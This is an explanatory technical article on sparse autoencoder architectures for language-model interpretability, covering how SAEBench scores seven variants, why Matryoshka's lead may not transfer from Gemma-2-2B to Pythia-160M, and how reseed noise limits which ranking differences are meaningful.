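# Whether sparse autoencoder architecture rankings hold across models, layers and activation sites

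## Sparse autoencoder variants, where they are trained and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activations into simpler parts. The language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which its layers revise one after another. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to unrelated things. Several lines of evidence suggest that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and that an activation is roughly a sum of the few directions that apply to the token. An SAE is trained to find those directions without labels, by learning a large dictionary of directions and representing each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them.

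Sparse autoencoders for language models became popular in 2023, and researchers have been modifying the design ever since. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark usually used to choose among the variants, trained seven of them and scored them on eight metrics. The activations came from one middle layer of each of two models: Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The ranking of the variants may not hold for a different model or a different part of the same model. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the variants change, which vectors they train on and what the scores measure.

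### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

W_E and W_D are learned weight matrices, b_E and b_D are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and its corresponding column in W_D is its direction in the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, usefully reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly represents, which an SAE may or may not have found.

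An SAE's width is its number of latents. Widths in SAEBench run from about 4,000 to about 65,000, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, goes up to about a million. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ||h||₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values times a coefficient λ, so active latents increase the loss. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE with a worse reconstruction.

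Suppose an SAE has four latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its input is the activation x = (3, 4, 2). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with biases of −5, −5, 0 and 0, and the decoder bias is zero. For the first two latents, the encoder computes 3 − 5 = −2 and 4 − 5 = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. It computes 2 for the third latent and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the fourth. The decoder then adds 2 × (0, 0, 1) to 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives exactly (3, 4, 2). With λ = 1, the reconstruction error is 0 and the sparsity penalty is 2 + 5 = 7, so the loss is 7. Training favours this solution over rebuilding x from the three axis directions, which would need latents of 3, 4 and 2 and so have a penalty of 9.

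The same example shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. Lowering the biases of the third and fourth latents to −0.5 reduces their values to 1.5 and 4.5. The reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6, 1.5), the squared error rises to 0.5 and the penalty falls to 6. The loss therefore falls from 7 to 6.5, although the reconstruction is worse and the same number of latents are active. This effect, called shrinkage, makes an SAE with an L1 penalty systematically underestimate how strongly its latents should fire.

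The penalty also has a loophole, because halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. The original recipe prevented this by forcing every dictionary direction to have length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty, and SAEBench cites this version for its baseline.

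An L1 penalty is a substitute for directly penalizing L0, the number of active latents. L0 changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Most of the variants try to get around this problem.

### The seven variants

The ReLU SAE is the design above, and the other six modify it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers now use the ReLU SAE mainly as a baseline. They caution that a comparison against it partly measures shrinkage rather than the quality of the dictionary.

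The Gated SAE, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, targets shrinkage directly. They observed that the encoder both detects which latents apply and estimates how strongly. Only detection needs sparsity pressure, so they split the encoder into a gate that switches each latent on or off and a magnitude path that sets the value of each active latent, and applied the L1 penalty only to the gate. In the toy case, the gate would select the third and fourth latents, and the magnitude path could set their values to 2 and 5. An on/off switch has no slope either, so the penalty acts on the gate's values before the switch. An extra loss term requires those values to give a decent reconstruction by themselves, which keeps the gate useful. The two paths share their directions and differ only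 in scale and bias, so the design adds few parameters, but each training step takes about 50% more computation.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is just the squared error. This avoids the penalty's shrinking effect on the surviving values. It also lets researchers get an L0 of 40 by setting k to 40, instead of searching for the right λ. Without countermeasures, however, up to 90% of the latents died in some runs, meaning they stopped activating on any input. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

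TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the n × k largest values across a training batch of n tokens. For example, suppose k is 2 and the batch holds two tokens, one with candidate values 9, 7, 6 and 1 and the other with 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 3, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one, but the average is still 2. After training, a single fixed threshold, estimated from training batches, replaces the batch-wide selection so that a token's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

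JumpReLU trains with a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with a latent whose value is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets those low values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also reduces the true values, which is the same shrinkage problem. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the true values.

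The JumpReLU loss penalises L0 instead of L1. For almost any single token, a slight change to a threshold doesn't change the loss, so the threshold's gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because some values always lie close to the threshold. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, a stand-in gradient that takes effect only when a value falls within a narrow window around the threshold. The width of this window, called the bandwidth, must also be chosen. A Gated SAE whose two paths share directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, so they differ mainly in how they are trained.

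P-anneal keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the sparsity penalty during training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, using models trained to predict chess and Othello moves. The penalty on a latent with value h is h^p. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches zero, every active latent receives the same penalty whatever its value, so the total becomes L0. In the toy case, the values 5 and 2 give a total penalty of 7 at p = 1, but only 1.38 + 1.15 = 2.53 at p = 0.2, fairly close to the L0 count of 2. Starting with a low p does not work well because the loss then has many local optima where training can get stuck. P-anneal therefore holds p at 1 for a while and then lowers it steadily to 0.2, readjusting λ to keep the overall pressure roughly constant.

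All the changes so far concern how to get a good reconstruction from few latents. Matryoshka SAEs come from the worry that this is partly the wrong goal. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three ways in which sparsity pressure distorts a dictionary:

- Feature splitting: a general latent for punctuation gives way to separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no latent for punctuation as such remains.
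- Feature absorption: the general latent survives with holes in it. A latent for female names stops firing on "Lily" because a special "Lily" latent has taken over that case.
- Feature composition: "red" and "triangle" merge into one latent for red triangles, since one active latent is cheaper than two.

All three tend to get worse as the dictionary grows. The Matryoshka remedy is to nest dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first m₂ latents (a larger set that includes the first m₁) must do so too, and so on up to the full width. The loss is the sum of all these squared errors:

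loss = Σ ||x − x̂_m||² + auxiliary loss, summed over the sizes m, where x̂_m uses only the first m latents

A small dictionary has too few latents to give each punctuation mark its own, so its early latents have to represent punctuation in general. Later latents can add detail about commas, but the early latents still have to represent commas, because they must also reconstruct the input without the later ones. SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE, called Matryoshka BatchTopK, selects its active latents by the BatchTopK rule, so comparing it with plain BatchTopK comes close to isolating the effect of nesting.

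The variants also differ in which settings a user has to tune. The list below includes the settings Barez and colleagues give for the main designs, and adds those for P-anneal and Matryoshka.

| Variant | Source of sparsity | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 penalty on all latents | λ |
| Gated | L1 penalty on the gate only | λ |
| TopK | fixed count per token | k |
| BatchTopK | fixed count per batch | k |
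| JumpReLU | learned thresholds with an L0 penalty | λ, bandwidth, starting threshold |
| P-anneal | penalty that moves from L1 towards L0 | λ, final p, when p starts to fall |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | fixed count per batch | k, sizes of the nested dictionaries |

Reconstruction improves as L0 rises, so a fair comparison of two variants requires the same L0, but only the three TopK designs let the user set it. For the others, researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each. SAEBench targeted six L0 values (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), but its penalty-trained SAEs did not always match them. According to the BatchTopK paper, the original JumpReLU comparison chose the SAEs nearest to a desired L0 and so compared SAEs with quite different sparsity.

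### Where in the model the activations come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of similar blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description that most interpretability work now uses. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that word or word piece). A block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately. Each takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it:

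r′ = r + attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

Here r is the stream entering the block and r″ is the stream leaving it. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

A block therefore has three activation sites where vectors can be collected for an SAE: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the block. The first two are single contributions to the residual stream, which is a running total. Gemma-2-2B has 26 blocks, numbered from 0, so the residual stream after layer 12 is the sum of 27 vectors: the embedding, 13 attention outputs and 13 MLP outputs. An SAE trained there has to represent the token itself and everything the model has computed about it so far, while an SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 12 has to represent only what that MLP added.

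The same site name can refer to different vectors. In Gemma Scope, the residual site is the residual stream after the MLP output has been added. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and Lieberum and colleagues collect the output after that rescaling, so their SAE trains on exactly the vector that is added. For attention, they collect the concatenated outputs of the layer's parallel heads, before the final linear map that mixes them and before the rescaling. The Gated SAE experiments also took attention outputs before that map. Other papers may use "attention output" for a different vector, so the definition is worth checking.

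*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to attention outputs after earlier studies had covered MLP layers and the residual stream. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still call attention outputs the least studied of the three sites. For MLPs, they recommend transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Because this is a different task, comparisons of SAE variants do not cover transcoders.

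A setting is one combination of language model, layer and activation site. SAEBench's own comparison of seven architectures covers two settings, the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

### What the eight scores measure

One way to judge an SAE is to measure how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0. Researchers often report this as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. But a useless SAE can score well on this measure. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could keep one latent for every possible activation and reach perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1, while revealing nothing about the model. SAEBench therefore also scores properties that users of SAEs care about.

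**Loss recovered** measures whether the language model still works when the reconstruction stands in for the real activation. Let H_orig be the model's normal next-token prediction loss, H_SAE its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_zero its loss with the activation set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

If those losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (2.7 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.98. Even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. The plain increase in loss, H_SAE − H_orig, avoids this problem, and Gemma Scope uses it as its main measure. Both measures are hard to compare across sites, because an error in the residual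 stream affects everything later layers receive, while an error in one MLP's output affects only one contribution among many.

**Automated interpretability** tests whether a latent's behaviour has a describable pattern. A language model (GPT-4o mini in SAEBench) is given passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description of it. A judge model then uses the description to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled set of 14, ten of them random and four drawn from passages where the latent fires. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. The effective baseline is 71% rather than zero, because a judge that picked nothing would still be right about the ten random passages.

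**Sparse probing** tests whether individual latents correspond to human-labelled concepts, such as a text's language, its sentiment or its subject's profession. For each of 35 yes/no tasks, the evaluation finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The main results use k = 1, so each classifier uses a single latent.

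**Feature absorption** measures how often a general latent has the holes described above, using the first letters of words as the test concept. A classifier trained on the model's activations (a probe) gives a reference direction for, say, "starts with S". The evaluation finds the main latents for that letter, then measures how much of the reference direction on each word comes from them and how much from other latents that stand in for them on that word. If the main latent contributes 1 unit on the word "short" and a special "short" latent contributes 3, the absorption score for that word is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Words with no sign of absorption score zero. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so higher is better. This form of the metric works at any layer, while an earlier form worked only in early and middle layers because it relied on how deleting a latent affects the model's spelling.

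**RAVEL** (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an SAE represents different facts about the same thing in separate latents. For example, the evaluation copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the model continue. If the SAE separates the facts well, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still gives French as its language. A trained mask chooses which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

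**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether one can delete a concept by switching off a few latents. The evaluation trains a classifier on a deliberately lopsided set of biographies, for example only male professors and female nurses, so that it mixes up gender with profession. It then sets to zero the latents most tied to gender (20 of them in the main results) and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

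SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy was 0.60 before removal and 0.75 after, and 0.90 is the best possible, the score is 0.5. A second group of tests does the same with product reviews, where sentiment is the unwanted signal.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends the idea to several classes and doesn't need lopsided data. The evaluation trains one classifier per class, finds the latents that matter most for each class, and sets one class's latents to zero at a time. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. For example, average drops of 0.20 for the targeted class and 0.02 for the others give a score of 0.18. SAEBench's printed formula uses changes in accuracy rather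 than drops, which would make good scores negative, so a reimplementation needs the opposite sign.

**Unlearning** tests whether an SAE can help remove a body of knowledge from a model. The evaluation selects latents that fire often on biology texts related to dangerous knowledge and rarely on Wikipedia text, then sets them to large negative values whenever they activate. It repeats this at several strengths and keeps only the runs in which accuracy on unrelated exam questions stays above 0.99. The score is the lowest accuracy on the dangerous-biology questions among those runs.

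These metrics differ widely in what the language model must already be able to do. Sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP need labelled concepts, unlike loss recovered and automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues point out that all four assume a model that already represents things like spelling, professions and demographics robustly. If the model barely represents profession at the chosen layer, no SAE can recover it there, so a low score is weak evidence about the variant. For RAVEL and unlearning, the model must also give correct answers, because these metrics test whether an intervention changes them. RAVEL keeps the entities and prompts that the model handles best. Unlearning keeps only the questions the model gets right in every ordering of the answer options, and Gemma-2-2B did well enough on just one of the existing unlearning test sets.

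## The benchmark ranking and the exact claim to test

SAEBench's ranking of SAE architectures depends on the metric, the L0 and the width, and some of its results don't appear in the second language model it tested. People who cite SAEBench tend to remember only that Matryoshka SAEs are the best. For example, *CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark of SAE interpretability, describes Matryoshka as the variant SAEBench found to be "the strongest-performing SAE". Anyone who wants to know whether "the ranking" holds elsewhere therefore first has to decide which result they mean.

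### What SAEBench trained

Karvonen and colleagues trained each of the seven variants at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, or 4k, 16k and 65k) and six target L0 values, on both language models. That makes 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs. They trained one SAE per combination, so the suite can't show how much a score would change if an SAE were retrained from a different random start.

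All 252 SAEs work on the residual stream at a single layer of each model. SAEBench therefore does not compare the variants on MLP or attention outputs, or at a second layer of the same model. SAEBench lists other layers, model sizes and model architectures among the things its results may not cover.

Within those two settings, SAEBench trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. Differences in these factors therefore can't explain a difference between variants. But Bussmann and colleagues report that a Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionaries takes about 50% longer to train, so someone with a fixed computing budget could train a BatchTopK SAE on more tokens. SAEBench doesn't show which would perform better under that budget.

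### Which variant came first on which metric

The main results are for the 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the order on each metric as far as the two papers describe it, for L0 values between roughly 40 and 200 unless otherwise noted.

| Metric | First | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, at L0 below about 100 | ReLU last |
| Feature absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU last; P-anneal ahead of Gated |
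| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to it | ReLU scores highest overall, at L0 above 200 |
| Automated interpretability | no clear winner | Matryoshka about level with BatchTopK |
| Unlearning | no clear winner | ReLU comparable to the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues give a full ranking only for reconstruction. At an L0 below about 100, the order from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five perform roughly equally, and only P-anneal and ReLU remain worse.

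Karvonen and colleagues claim in their paper that Matryoshka performs best on five of the eight metrics. They count sparse probing among the five, but their post announcing the results calls Matryoshka only "near best" there. The post also says that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark. So on most metrics the evidence supports something like three tiers, with Matryoshka at the top, ReLU at the bottom and the other five in between. Requiring the same order of all seven architectures in another model would be a stricter test than the original result supports.

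The Matryoshka paper shows how much the top-ranked architectures differ. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and BatchTopK explained 72%. Matryoshka's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK needed three latents on average to capture the first letter of a word, and Matryoshka needed one. Losing two points of variance for a tenfold drop in absorption looks like a very good trade, which probably explains the enthusiasm for Matryoshka SAEs.

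However, the paper uses SAEBench's own baseline SAEs in the same Gemma setting, and the two papers share authors, so its result is not independent of SAEBench's. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a better check because it uses artificial activations built from known directions. Matryoshka SAEs again recovered the true directions best and reconstructed the activations poorly. But about two thirds of the artificial features sit in trees of general and specific features, as Chanin (2026) describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and Matryoshka SAEs are designed for exactly that structure. The result shows that they do well when the structure is present, but not how much of it a given layer of a language model contains.

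### Why "the best variant" is several claims

For the same SAEs in the same setting, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than Matryoshka at low L0, but Matryoshka does better on absorption. Reconstruction is the relevant metric for someone who wants to substitute the SAE's output for the real activations, while absorption is relevant for someone who wants a latent for a general concept to fire whenever the concept applies.

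Averaging the scores would not settle which architecture is best. Karvonen and colleagues decline to average them because the metrics have different scales and noise levels, so any weighting would be arbitrary. Zhang and Wang (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*: the field never stated what goal the metrics jointly serve. Without a goal, there is no basis for choosing the weights. Adding another metric can also change the winner. *CE-Bench* compared six of the variants, excluding Matryoshka, in the same Gemma setting and found that TopK and P-anneal had the most interpretable latents, even though P-anneal ranks second to last on reconstruction.

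Even with the metric fixed, the winner can change with L0. On single-latent probing, Matryoshka is at or near the top in the usual L0 range, but 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 score highest overall. Above 200, Matryoshka often has no advantage on the other metrics either. This matters especially for TPP and RAVEL, because scores on both tend to improve at L0 above 400. Comparing two variants at the same moderate L0 can therefore give a different winner from comparing each at its own best L0.

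Width matters for a similar reason. As dictionaries grow from 4k to 65k latents, absorption gets worse for most variants and their SCR scores fall, while Matryoshka roughly holds its absorption score and generally improves on SCR. Much of its lead therefore comes from the other variants getting worse. The paper reports similar trends at smaller widths, with less separation between variants. The post goes further, saying the improvements may be "diminished or non-existent" at those widths, so the headline result may not hold for a 4k SAE.

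The names of the metrics and variants also leave some settings unspecified. SCR and TPP depend on how many latents are switched off. The order of the variants is stable when that number is between 5 and 50, but not at 500. "Matryoshka" also refers to a family of designs. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, loss recovered improved but absorption and SCR got worse, which put the three-dictionary version between standard Matryoshka and BatchTopK.

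The training method can affect an SAE's ranking as much as the architecture does. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than the newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better way of training ReLU SAEs, and ReLU became the worst architecture on absorption. They think the original ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead. The two releases also define the absorption score somewhat differently, which may account for part of the change.

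### The second language model disagrees

SAEBench ran a small transfer test by training the same variants on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues report that reconstruction trends agree between the two models. But the four metrics that rely on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption) show substantially different patterns. In particular, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR does not appear in Pythia-160M.

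They attribute this to the small model representing the concepts too weakly for these metrics to work properly, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, which they consider closer to real-world use. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it means the headline result comes from the model in which the advantage showed up.

The explanation is plausible given the SCR formula, which divides the accuracy gained by removing the unwanted concept by the largest gain possible. Suppose that in a strong model the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60 and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.90. An SAE that raises accuracy by 0.03 then scores 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1. In a weak model, the classifier trained on profession might reach only 0.66. The same gain of 0.03 now scores 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5, and an accidental loss of 0.03 scores −0.5. Weak concepts lower SCR and can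 also make it erratic, which can put the variants in almost any order.

There are at least two rival explanations for the apparent reversal. BatchTopK may really separate concepts better than Matryoshka in Pythia-160M, or the metric may be at fault, since Chanin judges SCR and TPP too unreliable for evaluating SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) retrained both variants for *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Matryoshka led BatchTopK on SCR by 0.433 to 0.261 in Gemma-2-2B, but in Pythia-160M Matryoshka scored −0.154 and BatchTopK −0.061. BatchTopK's lead in Pythia is only nominal, because the negative scores mean that removing the unwanted concept made the classifier worse with both SAEs.

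To test whether weak concepts explain the apparent reversal, one could compare the variants only on concepts that a classifier on raw activations detects about as well in Pythia-160M as in Gemma-2-2B. If Matryoshka regains its lead on those concepts, weak concepts were the problem. If BatchTopK leads by more than noise would produce, the reversal is real. Karvonen and colleagues don't report such a check. Another test would be to train the variants on larger Pythia models. If weak concepts are the cause, Matryoshka's lead should emerge as the models improve.

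Two results elsewhere in these papers make the weak-concept explanation look incomplete:

- Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random, untrained weights. Classifiers on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one, yet the SAEs for the random model had the higher TPP scores. Weaker concepts can evidently raise a score. The authors warn against comparing TPP scores across models for this reason, so a transfer test should compare the order of the variants within each model.
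- Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka on a small model trained only on chess games. It did about as well as ReLU, P-anneal, Gated and TopK up to an L0 of 150, and slightly worse above that. A chess model presumably has to track the board in order to predict moves, so weak concepts are an unlikely reason for the missing advantage. The chess metrics are different from SAEBench's, though, so this is only a hint.

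Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the drop at high L0 occurs because the chess model's activation vectors have only 512 entries, which makes 150 active latents a large number. The same may apply to Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 entries, compared with 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. An L0 of 160 is 21% of the vector's length in Pythia but 7% in Gemma, so two SAEs with the same L0 are not equally sparse relative to vector length. The layers also differ in relative depth, since layer 8 comes after nine of Pythia-160M's 12 blocks and layer 12 comes after 13 of Gemma-2-2B's 26. With so many differences between the two settings, the safest conclusion is that Matryoshka's SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, for unknown reasons. This is far from enough to show that BatchTopK is the better choice there.

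SAEBench includes scores from one more language model, but they don't help with the ranking. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. These are all JumpReLU SAEs, so the collection has no other variant to rank them against. They also can't be compared with SAEBench's own SAEs, because the training data, number of tokens and length of the training texts differ. The scores do show that results depend on the layer. For example, unlearning scores are close to zero at the last of the three layers in both models, whatever the SAE width.

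### How to write a claim that can be tested

All these complications suggest a standard form for claims about variants:

> In [setting], at width [w] and a measured L0 between [a] and [b], variant A scores at least [margin] better than variant B on [metric], when both follow [recipe].

The claim compares two variants because people usually have to choose between two, and because a pair is much easier to test than a ranking of seven. It has to use the measured L0, since training can miss its target badly. In the Pythia-160M comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the target was 80 and both SAEs ended up above 260. The margin should be large enough to matter to the user and larger than noise alone would produce.

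Here is the form filled in for one of SAEBench's less dramatic results:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variants | Matryoshka BatchTopK with five nested dictionaries, over BatchTopK |
| Metric | SAEBench's sparse probing accuracy, using one latent |
| Margin | 0.035 |
| L0 | measured values within 10% of 40, 80 and 160 |
| Width | 65k |
| Setting | residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B |
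| Recipe | SAEBench's, with 500 million tokens of The Pile |

The margin comes from Chanin, who evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE of this width at this layer five times. On this metric, the smallest reliable difference between two single evaluations was 0.035. This figure covers only the randomness of the evaluation, so differences between training runs may require a larger margin.

The criteria for judging the claim should be set in advance. The claim holds if Matryoshka leads BatchTopK by at least 0.035 at all three L0 values, and the order is reversed if BatchTopK leads by at least that much at all three. Any other result leaves the claim undecided, which is acceptable when the scores are close.

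A claim about transfer consists of two such claims that differ only in the setting. For example, the first could be about the "residual stream after layer 12" and the second about the "MLP output of layer 12". Both have to be tested with the same recipe. If Matryoshka doesn't beat BatchTopK by the margin in the residual stream, there is no lead to transfer, and a tie at the MLP output doesn't show whether rankings carry over.

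## Telling a changed ranking from measurement noise

Suppose Matryoshka beats BatchTopK by 0.02 on sparse probing in one model and loses by 0.02 in another. Chance alone can produce a reversal of that size. SAEBench's metrics sample texts and latents at random and train small classifiers, so evaluating the same SAE with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. The spread of those scores is reseed noise. Training is also random, so two SAEs with the same recipe but different random starts learn somewhat different dictionaries. The spread between their scores is training-seed noise. A lead is evidence of a difference between the variants only if it is larger than both kinds of noise would produce.

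SAEBench's results don't show either kind of noise. They include only one SAE per combination, so they can't show how much scores vary between training seeds. Karvonen and colleagues also required every metric to be deterministic, so a second run with the same seed returns the same score, even if that score is imprecise.

### How much a score moves when the SAE stays the same

Chanin measured reseed noise in an audit of SAEBench published in May 2026. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with a different seed each time, on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin also turned off activation caching so that no run reused another's data.

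In the table, "top-50" means that the evaluation switched off 50 latents, and k is the number of latents a classifier could use. Sae-probes is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifiers more carefully.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
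| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, intended changes only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

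The last column is the gap that two SAEs, each evaluated once, must exceed before one can call them different at the usual 95% level. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.776 (its value for 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom):

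smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035, so the 0.02 lead in the opening example is well within the noise. For TPP top-50, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the score itself, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for the difference to exceed the noise.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula for S evaluations is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three evaluations this gives 2.27s. The figure in the paper's text, about 1.6s, is too low.

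The thresholds also apply to one pair at a time. Seven variants form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, an average of about one pair would still differ by more than the 95% threshold.

Someone working with another model needs to know whether these noise levels carry over. Chanin repeated the measurement on three more SAEs: a 16k one for the same Gemma layer, one for layer 6 of GPT-2 small and one for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. These are the standard deviations:

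| Metric | Gemma, 65k | Gemma, 16k | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

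Probing and automated interpretability are again broadly steadier than SCR and TPP relative to their scores. Chanin describes the noise as varying up to about twofold between SAEs, but SCR top-500 is more than eight times as noisy on GPT-2 small as on Llama. Some of this gap is estimation error, since five runs only narrow σ to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, but that can't explain all of it. A threshold from Gemma is therefore at best a rough guide for another model. All four SAEs also work on the residual stream, so the noise at MLP and attention outputs is unmeasured.

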